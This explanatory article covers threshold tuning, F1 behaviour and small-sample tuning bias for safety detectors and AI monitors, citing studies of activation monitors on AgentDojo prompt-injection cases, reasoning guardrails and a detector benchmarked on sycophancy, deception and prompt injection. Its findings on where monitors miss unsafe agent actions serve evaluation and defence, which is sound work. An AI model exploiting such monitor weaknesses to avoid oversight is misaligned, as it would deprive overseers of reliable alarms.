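# How sensitive F1 scores are to detection thresholds, and when a detector is robust enough to deploy

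## Thresholds, detection settings and the F1 score

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that examines what an AI system reads or produces and raises an alarm at signs of harm. Most detectors work in two stages. A model gives each item a score, higher for more suspicious items, and a rule then turns scores into alarms. The simplest rule is a threshold, which flags any item that scores at or above a fixed number. Many detectors have other numbers that affect how scores become alarms, such as the length of the stretch they examine at once or the number of suspicious steps they require before an alarm. The developer chooses all of these numbers, including the threshold, and they are called detection hyperparameters, or settings for short.

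Developers often choose thresholds and other detection settings by trying many combinations on a small set of labelled examples and keeping the one with the highest F1 score, a summary of detection quality that runs from 0 to 1. A slightly different threshold or another sample might have given a much lower score, so anyone deciding whether to rely on the detector will want to know how much of the score is due to the detector itself and how much to those particular settings and examples.

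### From scores to alarms

scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to a widely used Python library for machine learning, explains the two stages with a weather forecast. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem; whether to take an umbrella is a decision. Moving the threshold leaves every score as it was, and only the decisions change.

A detector can rank cases well and still miss the unsafe ones at its chosen threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied monitors that read the internal activations of a language model. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain instructions planted to hijack an AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling tools). One monitor scored a randomly drawn unsafe attempt higher than a randomly drawn safe one about 92% of the time. But at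 the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. On Gao's account, an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold together.

An invented detector with those three parts reads ten-step agent transcripts, gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and flags a transcript when at least k steps score t or higher. In one transcript, the steps score 0.12, 0.31, 0.08, 0.74, 0.66, 0.22, 0.81, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.69. With t = 0.70 and k = 2, the detector flags it because steps 4 and 7 reach the threshold. If t rises to 0.75, only step 7 reaches it, and the detector no longer flags the transcript. The same happens if t stays at 0.70 and k rises to 3. Lowering t to 0.65 with k = 3 makes the detector flag the transcript again, because four steps now reach the threshold, so a change in one setting can partly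 offset a change in the other.

The minimum count k limits false alarms, which accumulate over steps. If each of ten steps in a safe transcript independently has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, as Gao calculates. The chance falls to 8.6% for at least two crossings and 1.2% for at least three. Real steps are seldom independent (an agent that handles password files in step 3 is probably still handling them in step 4). Without independence, the chance of at least one crossing could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

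*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a rule of this kind. The monitor checks from a chip's electrical current whether the chip is running the work its operator declared. An alarm starts when 3 of 5 consecutive time windows look wrong and ends after 5 clean windows in a row. Other detectors combine step scores without counting how many exceed a threshold. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) compares three ways of reducing a trajectory's step scores to one number. The mean can dilute a brief but critical peak, and a single misjudged step can distort the maximum, so the paper uses the 95th percentile as a compromise. For the invented detector, k = 1 is the same as thresholding the maximum, and k = 2 is the same as thresholding the second-highest score.

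### The confusion matrix and F1

Suppose the developer of the ten-step detector has 60 labelled transcripts, 15 unsafe and 45 safe, and tries values of t and k until F1 is as high as it will go. The winning combination is the tuned setting. It catches 14 of the unsafe transcripts, misses 1 and raises 3 false alarms. These figures are also invented. A confusion matrix sorts the outcomes by what each transcript was and what the detector did with it:

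| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 14 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
| Safe | 3 false positives (FP) | 42 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly unsafe, TP/(TP+FP), here 14/17 or 0.824. Recall is the share of unsafe transcripts that the detector flags, TP/(TP+FN), here 14/15 or 0.933. The false-alarm rate, also known as the false-positive rate, is the share of safe transcripts that it flags, FP/(FP+TN), or 3/45, about 0.067. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are unsafe, 15/60 or 0.25. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

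F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 28 / (28 + 3 + 1) = 0.875.

Zero is not the natural point of comparison for that figure, since flagging all 60 transcripts would already score 0.40 at this base rate.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, point out that once the number of positives in a dataset is fixed, only two of the four counts can vary independently. For this fold the number of misses and the number of false alarms therefore determine F1 completely, and a small table covers everything within one transcript of the tuned result in either direction:

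| | 2 false alarms | 3 false alarms | 4 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 misses | 0.938 | 0.909 | 0.882 |
| 1 miss | 0.903 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| 2 misses | 0.867 | 0.839 | 0.813 |

One more miss lowers F1 from 0.875 to 0.839, while one more false alarm lowers it to 0.848. A single transcript therefore changes F1 by about 3 to 4 points, where a point is 0.01. As t moves, F1 on this fold stays constant until a transcript's classification changes, and then it jumps. When two settings differ by three points, one transcript may account for the whole difference.

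The formula also treats misses and false alarms as interchangeable, though an operator might not. A setting that caught only 12 of the 15 unsafe transcripts but raised no false alarms would score 24/27, or 0.889, slightly above the tuned setting, despite having three times as many misses. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data*, warns that F1 reported alone can hide high precision with low recall, or the reverse. Lipton and colleagues consider precision and recall reported separately more informative than F1.

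The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class counts as positive. If "safe" were the positive class, the same 60 decisions would score 84/88, or 0.955. Some papers report macro-F1, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.915 for this fold. That is four points above the unsafe class's F1 for the same detector, so readers comparing figures across papers need to check which version each one uses.

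### Validation folds, test sets and operating points

The 60 transcripts are a validation fold, which is a set of labelled items that the developer uses to choose the settings. A test set is a separate set of labelled items used only to measure performance. As scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* explains, if a developer keeps adjusting settings until the test score looks best, knowledge of the test set leaks into the detector and the score no longer measures performance on new data. The 0.875 already has this problem. The developer picked t and k because they did well on these transcripts, so the score probably overstates the detector's performance. The developer should train the scoring model on a third set of data, because tuning a threshold on the model's own training examples risks overfitting.

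Labels are expensive, and when there are only 60, setting some aside for testing leaves few for choosing t and k. Cross-validation reuses them. The developer splits the fold into, for example, five groups of 12, chooses t and k on four of the groups, scores the fifth, repeats this until each group has been scored, and averages the results. Random groups could easily contain very few unsafe transcripts, or none. Stratified splitting gives each group the same mix, here 3 unsafe and 9 safe, but according to scikit-learn's documentation it also makes the groups more alike than chance would, so the spread between their scores understates the real uncertainty. Transcripts from the same task should be on the same side of every split, because otherwise the detector can score better by recognizing the task.

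Each choice of settings gives the detector an operating point, which is its recall and false-alarm rate at those settings. On this fold, the tuned setting has a recall of 0.933 and a false-alarm rate of 0.067. Both numbers are estimates from a sample, and the recall is rough because it is based on only 15 unsafe transcripts. Anglin calculates that even with 30 positives, an observed recall of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.719 to 0.955.

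### Settings that apply to stored scores

Testing other values of t and k takes almost no extra computation, because the detector scores the 600 steps only once. The developer saves the scores and can then evaluate any combination of settings by counting. Nineteen values of t and ten values of k make 190 combinations, which a laptop evaluates in well under a second.

Researchers can do much the same with recorded network traffic. *Cross-Domain Joint DDoS Detection in Multi-Controller SDN via Confidence-Based Entropy Fusion* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks that flood a network with requests, replayed ten recorded traces while varying one setting at a time. At default settings, the replay reproduced the live system's predictions exactly. This check is worth copying, because a sweep over stored data describes the deployed detector only if the two give the same predictions at one or more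 settings. Replay is limited when alarms change what happens next. If the real system halts an agent at the first alarm, the rest of the recorded transcript would never have existed, and Gao says such a system needs its own evaluation.

Training settings, such as the learning rate, change the scores themselves, so each new value means training the model again. A setting can also affect both training and detection. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage over many steps. A small classifier examines each step, and the monitor counts the steps whose result falls within a margin τ of the line between safe and unsafe. If the count exceeds a second setting, λ, a larger classifier takes over. Both settings can be changed without retraining. But τ also selects the examples used to train the larger classifier,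 so changing it on a finished monitor measures only part of its effect.

### Four claims behind the word "robust"

After a sweep, developers often call a detector robust to its settings, or simply robust. The word can refer to at least four claims, which require different tests.

| Claim | For the ten-step detector | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 is flat across settings | F1 stays near 0.875 on the same 60 transcripts as t and k move | A sweep of the settings, one at a time or jointly |
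| F1 holds on fresh items of the same kind | The tuned setting does about as well on new transcripts from the same source | A separate test set; resampling or cross-validation gives a partial answer |
| F1 holds on other data or models | The tuned setting still works on different tasks or a different agent | A test on the new source with the settings frozen |
| The detector is good enough to deploy | Its misses and false alarms stay within limits fixed beforehand | A comparison of test results with those limits, under the conditions of use |

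*DART* (2026), which presents a training method meant to keep a language model's answers from becoming more harmful, illustrates the claim about flatness. The method flags suspect cases by their change in toxicity, using the threshold that maximizes F1 on 400 labelled validation pairs, where F1 is 0.76. The paper then compares five thresholds by their precision and recall on the validation set and by the results after repair, and concludes that the method is robust across a range of them. This comparison is useful, but it does not check the F1 of 0.76 on new pairs.

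A detector's F1 score can barely change with its settings and still be much lower when the detector is trained on a different dataset. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, Liu and colleagues found that sweeping λ changed macro-F1 by less than 0.8 points. For two of their language models, monitors trained on ToxicChat scored about 88 to 90 on it. Monitors trained on a different safety dataset scored 72 to 75, about 15 points lower, even though the researchers had re-tuned τ and λ on ToxicChat examples.

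It is not always obvious beforehand whether new items are of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. Gao set a threshold on AgentDojo cases to keep the false-alarm rate under 10%, but the rate was 18.7% (14 of 75) on test cases built from other user tasks in the same benchmark. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.002. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which rules suited to servers were applied to AI agent sessions. The rules came from Falco, a tool that monitors operating-system events. At Falco's own threshold, every session, harmless or malicious, triggered at least one rule, so recall and the false-alarm rate were both 1.000.

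Even a detector that passes all these tests may be too weak for its job, and Gao treats validity for deployment as a separate claim. Before examining the operating points, he recorded a requirement of at least 0.80 recall at false-alarm budgets of both 5% and 10%. On two datasets the monitors ranked items very well and beat simpler text-based ones at the 5% budget, yet their recall was between 0.64 and 0.78. Gao's method also needs at least 59 independent safe cases to certify with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms under 5%. With k fixed beforehand, the 45 safe transcripts in the invented fold could support a limit of 10%, which requires 29, but not one of 5%.

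## What the formula for F1 says about moving a threshold

Lowering a threshold adds items to the flagged set, and raising it removes them. Whether F1 rises or falls depends on the share of those items that are unsafe and on the detector's F1 before the change. The exact condition, which follows from a few lines of algebra, determines the best threshold and explains why F1 barely changes near it. A flat F1 curve can also have other causes, and a very poor detector can produce one.

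### When flagging more items raises F1

Write D for the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, so that F1 = 2TP/D. Suppose that a band of scores just below the threshold holds u unsafe items and v safe ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to take in the band, true positives rise by u, false positives rise by v and false negatives fall by u. The score becomes

new F1 = (2TP + 2u) / (D + u + v).

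This is higher than 2TP/D when (2TP + 2u) × D is greater than 2TP × (D + u + v). Cancelling the common term 2TP × D leaves 2uD > 2TP(u + v), and dividing both sides by 2D(u + v) gives

u/(u + v) > TP/D = F1/2.

The left side is the share of items in the band that are unsafe, so flagging the band raises F1 when that share is greater than half the current F1.

The invented fold of 60 transcripts had an F1 of 0.875, half of which is 0.4375. Suppose a lower t catches the one missed transcript but also flags some safe ones. If it flags one safe transcript, half of the newly flagged transcripts are unsafe, which is more than 0.4375, and F1 rises to 30/34, or 0.882. If it flags two, only a third are unsafe, which is less than 0.4375, and F1 falls to 30/35, or 0.857.

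Lipton and colleagues turn this condition into a theorem about the best possible rule. They divide the range of scores into thin bands and ask which of them belong in the flagged set with the highest F1 of all, here called F*. If that set left out a band in which more than F*/2 of the items were unsafe, adding the band would push F1 above F*, which is impossible. If the set included a band in which less than F*/2 were unsafe, removing it would do the same. So the best rule flags a score when the share of unsafe items at that score is above F*/2 and leaves it alone when the share is below. (At exactly F*/2 it makes no difference.)

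The result is simplest for calibrated scores, where the share of items at score s that are unsafe is s, so 30% of the items that score 0.3 are unsafe. The best threshold is then F*/2, half the best F1. A calibrated detector whose best F1 is 0.74 should flag everything that scores 0.37 or higher. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold for a calibrated detector is never above 0.5.

Few detectors are that well calibrated, but they don't need to be to reach the best F1. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, prove that any score can reach it if the score ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities. Only the best threshold changes. If a score breaks that order, a single threshold may not be enough. Suppose that items scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 were mostly unsafe and items above 0.8 were mostly safe. The best set to flag would then be the middle band, which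 no single threshold could isolate.

The theorem is awkward to apply because the best threshold depends on F*, which depends on every item in the collection. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 0.1 probability of being positive. In a batch where it has the highest probability, the best rule flags it. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the best rule flags only items above about 1/3 and leaves the same item out. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) show in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* that maximizing F1 is equivalent to minimizing a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, but the right weights also depend on the best F1, so nobody knows them beforehand.

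*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) gives an equation for the best threshold, so it can still be found without trying every value. For a candidate threshold θ, the equation subtracts θ from each item's probability of being unsafe, counts negative results as zero, and averages over all items. The best θ makes this average equal to θ times the base rate. There is exactly one solution, because as θ rises, the average falls or stays level while θ times the base rate grows. The calculation needs no labels, provided that the probabilities are right.

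### Flagging everything

The condition on bands has an odd consequence for a detector whose scores carry no information. Suppose that such a detector flags a share q of all items, and that the base rate is b. Its flags fall on safe and unsafe items alike, so a share b of the flagged items is unsafe and its true positives are bq of the total. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items, which gives an expected score of

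F1 = 2bq/(q + b) = 2b/(1 + b/q).

As q grows, b/q shrinks and F1 rises. This detector therefore gets its highest F1, 2b/(1 + b), by flagging everything (q = 1). This all-positive baseline is 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, 0.18 at 10%, 0.40 at 25%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.89 at 80%.

Lipton and colleagues ran into the problem when building a system to tag biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853 subjects. They chose a threshold for each term to maximize macro-F1, here the average of all the terms' F1 scores. For some rare terms the model had almost no useful information, and maximizing F1 pushed the threshold close to zero. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.00023, half the term's best F1 of 0.00047. The system assigned several rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. A developer would notice such a low F1 in a detector with only one category, but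 could easily miss it in an average over thousands of categories.

A detector that flags every item has an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), where b is the fraction of items that are unsafe. Any detector can match this baseline by lowering its threshold until it flags everything, so its best F1 is never below the baseline. An F1 of 0.70 is well above the baseline if a quarter of the items are unsafe (0.40), but barely above it if half are (0.67).

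### Why a narrow sweep looks flat

An example with known score distributions makes it possible to calculate F1 at every threshold. Suppose that safe items have scores with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unsafe items have scores with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. These distributions are invented. A detector with such scores ranks a random unsafe item above a random safe one 92% of the time. With R for recall, A for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

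F1 = 2bR / (b + bR + (1 − b)A).

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 at 1% base rate | F1 at 25% base rate | F1 at 80% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.999 | 0.841 | 0.023 | 0.442 | 0.904 |
| 0.0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.038 | 0.562 | 0.930 |
| 1.0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.096 | 0.726 | 0.895 |
| 1.25 | 0.773 | 0.106 | 0.126 | 0.740 | 0.859 |
| 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.067 | 0.167 | 0.731 | 0.810 |
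| 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.267 | 0.638 | 0.664 |
| 2.5 | 0.309 | 0.006 | 0.321 | 0.465 | 0.471 |

At a 25% base rate, F1 peaks at 0.740 with a threshold of 1.28. An item that scores 1.28 has a 0.37 probability of being unsafe, which is half the peak F1, consistent with the theorem. F1 varies by 1.4 points between thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5. A developer who tried only that range would miss the ten-point drop from the peak at 2.0 and might call the detector insensitive to its threshold.

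Any smooth curve is level at its peak, so some flatness is guaranteed. The theorem also shows where this flatness comes from. Raising the threshold slightly above its best value unflags only items whose probability of being unsafe is close to F*/2. At exactly F*/2, flagging an item makes no difference to F1, so unflagging each of these items lowers F1 very little. Chzhen gives the exact loss in F1 for any rule compared with the best one. Each item that the two rules treat differently contributes the distance between its probability and F*/2, and every other item contributes zero. The loss is twice the average contribution over the whole collection, divided by the sum of the base rate and the share of items that the new rule flags.

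Doubling the move changes the classification of about twice as many items, and on average those items lie about twice as far from F*/2, so the loss in F1 is about four times as large. In the example at a 25% base rate, the loss is close to 0.19 times the square of the move. A move of 0.1 lowers F1 by 0.2 points, a move of 0.2 by 0.8 points and a move of 0.4 by about 3 points. This pattern holds around the optimum of practically any detector with smoothly distributed scores, good or bad. Finding little change in a narrow sweep is therefore mostly evidence that the developer's threshold was near a peak.

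Decision analysts call the pattern a flat maximum. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (2013) reports one in a diagnostic system whose conclusions depend on a large network of probabilities. Adding a small amount of random noise to all the probabilities at once lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 88.3% to 86.0%. The study also found that the diagnoses were more sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1 than to the others.

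A detector's behavior can change across the sweep even when its F1 stays flat. As the threshold rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the share of unsafe items that the example detector misses nearly doubles, from 16% to 31%, while its false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 7%. F1 stays level because the two changes offset each other in its formula.

The flat top of the F1 curve is hard to see on a small fold. Moving the threshold by 0.1 near the optimum changes the classification of about 2% of items, or roughly one transcript in 60. The move lowers the true F1 by 0.2 points, but one transcript can change the measured F1 by 3 or 4 points in either direction.

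The argument about small moves also requires a setting that can move by small amounts. The minimum count k in the ten-step detector is a whole number, so it can't change by less than 1. Going from 2 to 3 may reclassify many transcripts at once, including some that are far from the borderline, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that the effect on F1 will be small.

### The same threshold at another base rate

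If unsafe items make up 1% of the total instead of 25%, the example detector's best threshold moves from 1.28 to about 2.47, and its best F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.32. Keeping the threshold at 1.25 would give an F1 of only 0.13. At that threshold, among 10,000 items, 100 of them unsafe, the detector would catch 77 unsafe items and raise about 1,046 false alarms. At 2.47 it would catch 32 and raise 67. The detector ranks items as well as before, but there are now 99 safe items for every unsafe one, so any given threshold produces far more false alarms for each unsafe item caught.

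*Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) describes the effect geometrically. On a plot of recall against false-alarm rate, all the operating points with the same F1 lie on a straight line, and the slope of the line depends on the base rate. Solving the formula for R at a fixed score F gives

R = F/(2 − F) × (1 + A(1 − b)/b).

To hold F1 at 0.74 when the base rate is 25%, a detector must gain about 1.8 points of recall for every point added to its false-alarm rate. At a 1% base rate, it must gain 58 points. At that base rate, even a detector that catches every unsafe item needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% or lower to reach 0.74.

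A developer can use this formula to estimate, from a test result, what F1 would be at the base rate expected in use, if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. The tuned setting scored 0.875 on the 60 transcripts, a quarter of which were unsafe, but it would score only 0.22 if 1% were unsafe. Test collections often contain a far larger share of unsafe items than real traffic, because collecting thousands of harmless examples for each harmful one would be wasteful.

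The base rate can also reverse a comparison of F1 scores. The example detector scores higher with a threshold of 1.25 than with 2.5 when the base rate is 25%, but higher with 2.5 when it is 1%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse in the same way, and warns that a researcher could choose the class balance at which a favoured method wins. The base rate also affects comparisons between datasets. In *Anomaly Detection* (2021), a hard artificial dataset yields a higher F1 than an easy one once the share of positives is adjusted. According to *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), macro-F1 has the same problem because each of the two scores it averages depends on the base rate.

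### Flat curves from weak detectors

At an 80% base rate, the example detector's F1 stays between 0.895 and 0.932 as the threshold rises from −1 to 1, while its false-alarm rate falls from 84% to 16%. A chart of F1 alone would make the threshold look almost irrelevant. F1 changes little because only 20% of items are safe, so flagging even a large share of them adds few false alarms. Flagging every item would give an F1 of 0.889, so most of the detector's score comes from the base rate.

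Chzhen considers the extreme case, in which every item has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being positive and the detector cannot distinguish any item from any other. Any threshold below 0.5 flags everything, so F1 stays at 2/3 over that whole range.

Scores can also be so coarse that moving the threshold changes nothing. Suppose that 200 of 1,200 items are unsafe, and that a detector gives a score of exactly 1 to 150 of the unsafe items and 60 of the safe ones, and exactly 0 to everything else. Every threshold between 0 and 1 produces the same alarms, so a sweep from 0.05 to 0.95 would show a constant recall of 75%, false-alarm rate of 6% and F1 of 0.73. But an operator who can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1% would find no threshold in that range that meets the limit. Keeping a random sixth of the alarms would lower the false-alarm rate to 1% on average, but recall would fall to 12.5%.

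*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports a real detector close to this condition. The paper compares ResponseGuard, a classifier that checks the answers of models that handle text and images, with a larger guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Their average F1 scores on harmful answers were nearly equal, at 0.773 for ResponseGuard and 0.766 for the reasoning guard. But 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when Na limited false alarms to 1%. ResponseGuard's scores were spread out and fairly well calibrated, with an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The comparison covers one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks. Na's earlier text-only study, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), also found that a small classifier without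 reasoning kept far more recall at a strict false-alarm limit.

A separate group at Apple had already found the same weakness and traced how it develops. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) stopped models partway through their reasoning and measured the probability that they would call the text unsafe. In one harmless example, that probability rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily. By the time the model gives its verdict, its mistakes have nearly the same scores as its correct answers, so a stricter threshold cannot separate them.

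Tightening the threshold greatly reduced recall in a safety classifier that the Apple group trained from the language model Llama-3-8B. With reasoning switched on, the classifier had a recall of 76.9% and a false-alarm rate of 15.3% at the default threshold of 0.5. At a threshold strict enough to hold false alarms to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. With reasoning switched off, recall at that limit was 40.0%, even though overall accuracy was lower. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and responses, recall with reasoning fell from 89.0% at the default threshold to zero at the 1% limit.

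Reasoning can also improve recall at the 1% limit. On a set of Covid-19 questions where the task was to spot unsupported answers, a different model had a recall of 70.6% at that limit with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false-alarm rate on that dataset, which was 2.4% even at the default threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2%. Scores from models that don't reason can saturate too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that the probabilities from ordinary toxicity and sentiment classifiers can bunch up near their upper limit.

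Scores with only a few distinct values cause a similar problem. When Chegini and colleagues asked a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100, its answers ranked items in much the same order as its internal probabilities. But it used too few different numbers to allow fine adjustment of the threshold. At the 1% limit without reasoning, average recall was 10.0% using stated confidence and 30.6% using internal probabilities.

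A developer can tell a broad optimum from a saturated score by counting how many items change classification during the sweep. In the bell-curve example at a 25% base rate, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 removes the flag from about 11% of items, and F1 stays level because the gain in precision offsets the loss in recall. With saturated scores, almost no items change classification, so the sweep barely tests the detector.

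### What the algebra cannot supply

All the figures for the two bell curves assume that unsafe scores average 2. If they averaged 1 in deployment, with everything else unchanged and a 25% base rate, F1 at the old best threshold of 1.28 would be 0.46 instead of 0.74. Choosing a new threshold would raise it only to 0.53. The formula gives F1 exactly once the score distributions are known, but the distributions in deployment have to be measured, because they depend on who uses the system, what they attempt and how the scoring model responds.

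Calculating a threshold from estimated probabilities does not avoid this problem. Chzhen shows that, under his assumptions, estimating each item's probability is harder than estimating the threshold. Extra unlabelled items improve the threshold estimate but not the overall rate at which the rule approaches the best F1. If the scoring model's probabilities are wrong for a new kind of attack, the calculated threshold will be wrong too.

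Some guarantees hold for every distribution, but they require a lot of data. Ye and colleagues prove a bound on how far a fixed classifier's F1 on a random sample can be from its true F1. At 95% confidence, the bound gives no limit for samples smaller than 613 items if a quarter are positive, or about 383,000 if 1% are. Methods that assume more can work with fewer items. Because the classifier must be fixed in advance, the bound also doesn't account for the overestimate of F1 that comes from tuning the threshold on the same sample, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse.

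## Resampling studies of thresholds tuned on small validation folds

A developer who keeps the settings with the highest F1 on a small fold can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the invented detector's tuned setting has a true F1 (its score on an unlimited supply of transcripts from the same source) of 0.80, while another combination of t and k would have reached 0.83. The developer lost three points by choosing the wrong setting. The tuned setting also scored 0.875 on the fold, which is 7.5 points too high. Finally, a test of the same setting on 60 new transcripts could easily give 0.74 or 0.86, because any sample of 60 measures F1 imprecisely.

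Researchers cannot separate these errors using a single fold, so they estimate them by drawing many small samples from a large collection, tuning the threshold on each sample, and testing it on items not used for tuning.

### How often a small sample picks the wrong threshold

Medical researchers face the same problem when they choose the cutoff for a screening questionnaire. Bhandari, Levis, Neupane and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods Distort Optimal Cutoffs and Accuracy Estimates of Depression Screening Tools*, used a database of 13,255 people who had answered a questionnaire on postnatal depression. They treated the database as the whole population, in which the best cutoff was 11. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and found the cutoff in each sample that maximized the sum of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). With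 samples of 100 people, this cutoff was 11 in only 30% of samples and ranged from 5 to 17. With samples of 1,000, it was 11 in 71% of samples and ranged from 8 to 13.

Most deployments don't need the exact best threshold. F1 is nearly flat around its peak, so even if most samples yield a different threshold, the loss in F1 is usually small. The large losses come from samples that yield a threshold far from the best one, such as 5 or 17.

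F1 is prone to such distant choices when unsafe items are rare. Lipton and colleagues show this with a detector whose scores carry no information, for which the best policy is to flag everything and collect the all-positive baseline of 2b/(1 + b). Suppose that a fold contains one item with the highest score and n others, of which bn are unsafe. With probability b, the top item happens to be unsafe. Flagging it alone then gives one true positive, no false alarms and bn misses, for an F1 of 2/(2 + bn). This beats flagging everything when

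2/(2 + bn) > 2b/(1 + b), which simplifies to n < (1 − b)/b².

Suppose a detector's scores are uninformative, but the top-scoring item in a validation fold happens to be unsafe. Flagging only that item gives a higher F1 than flagging everything if the fold has fewer than 12 other items at a base rate of 25%, 90 at 10% or 9,900 at 1%. With 1,000 other items and a base rate of 1%, F1 on the fold is 0.167 for flagging only that item and 0.020 for flagging everything. On new data, a threshold that high would flag about one item in a thousand, and F1 would be about 0.002. At this base rate, the top item is unsafe in only 1% of folds, but several unsafe items ranking in the top ten or twenty by chance can also mislead the developer. Informative scores make such errors less likely but don't remove their cause, which is that F1 is very noisy at thresholds that flag only a few items.

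Setting the threshold by a false-alarm target has a similar problem. Suppose a developer has 200 safe items and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which flags exactly 5% of them. If the scores have no ties, the true false-alarm rate over repeated samples follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 191 for any detector. The rate lies between 2.4% and 8.4% in 95% of samples. For the 45 safe transcripts of the invented fold, with the threshold at the second-highest score, the corresponding range is 0.5% to 11.8%.

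### How far the winning score is inflated

Leeflang and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*, simulated medical tests with known accuracy. When the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, choosing the cutoff that looked best in a sample of 40 people gave estimates of about 90% for both. With 200 people, the estimates were about 86%. More robust ways of choosing the cutoff, such as smoothing the curve of sensitivity against false alarms, reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions failed.

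This excess is called selection optimism. Suppose that 30 settings all have the same true F1 and that each measured score has a standard error of about 6 points, which is roughly right for a fold of 60. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 scores would be about 12 points too high on average. But neighbouring settings flag mostly the same items, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between every pair were 0.9, the excess would fall to about 4 points. The lowest of the 30 scores is too low for the same reason.

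Selection optimism grows with the number of settings, but more slowly when the settings behave alike. The invented detector has 190 combinations of t and k, but many of them give identical alarms on 60 transcripts, so the search has far fewer than 190 distinct chances to find a score that is high by luck.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured selection optimism in a detector of AI failures. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, and the researchers tested it on 44 benchmarks of problems such as sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. For each benchmark they had 15 to 40 strategies, which differed in the questions put to Jev or in how its answers were combined. They split the items in half, chose the best strategy on one half, and compared its score on the other half with the best score any strategy achieved there. They repeated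 this for 20 splits. Since the two halves are interchangeable, the average gap is the selection optimism for a fold of that size.

The median F1 gap was 3.9 points, and the largest was 17.6. The median gap in AUROC, the probability that a random positive item outranks a random negative one, was only 1.4 points. When the researchers chose among just five ways of reading the answers to a generic question, the F1 gap fell to 1.1 points. AUROC gaps were also smaller on benchmarks with more items. They were about 13 points on two benchmarks with fewer than 50 items, while the median was 0.8 points on benchmarks with at least 150 items and a reasonable share of both classes.

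A tuning method can inflate validation scores more than another and still choose better configurations. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) compared two ways of tuning a model's training settings. One validates every configuration on the same held-out items, and the other, called reshuffling, draws a new random split for each configuration. When performance was measured by AUROC, reshuffling widened the gap between the chosen configuration's validation score and its true score by 5.5 points. Yet the configurations it chose were slightly better, by 0.6 points relative to the best one tried. With a new split each time, one configuration is more likely to get an unusually easy set of items, so the top score is more inflated. But the same configurations no longer benefit from the quirks of a single split throughout the search.

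### When ten labels are enough

A small labelled sample can still help a lot if the existing threshold is bad. On 31 benchmarks, Guo and colleagues asked Jev one generic yes-or-no question, used the probability of "yes" as a score, and compared several ways of setting the threshold. For one method, they fitted the threshold on 10 randomly drawn labelled items, measured F1 on the rest, and repeated this 200 times.

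| Threshold | Median F1 over 31 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.706 |
| Fitted on 10 labelled items | 0.793 |
| Fitted on 20 labelled items | 0.797 |
| Fitted on one half, scored on the other, and the reverse | 0.822 |
| Oracle threshold | 0.849 |

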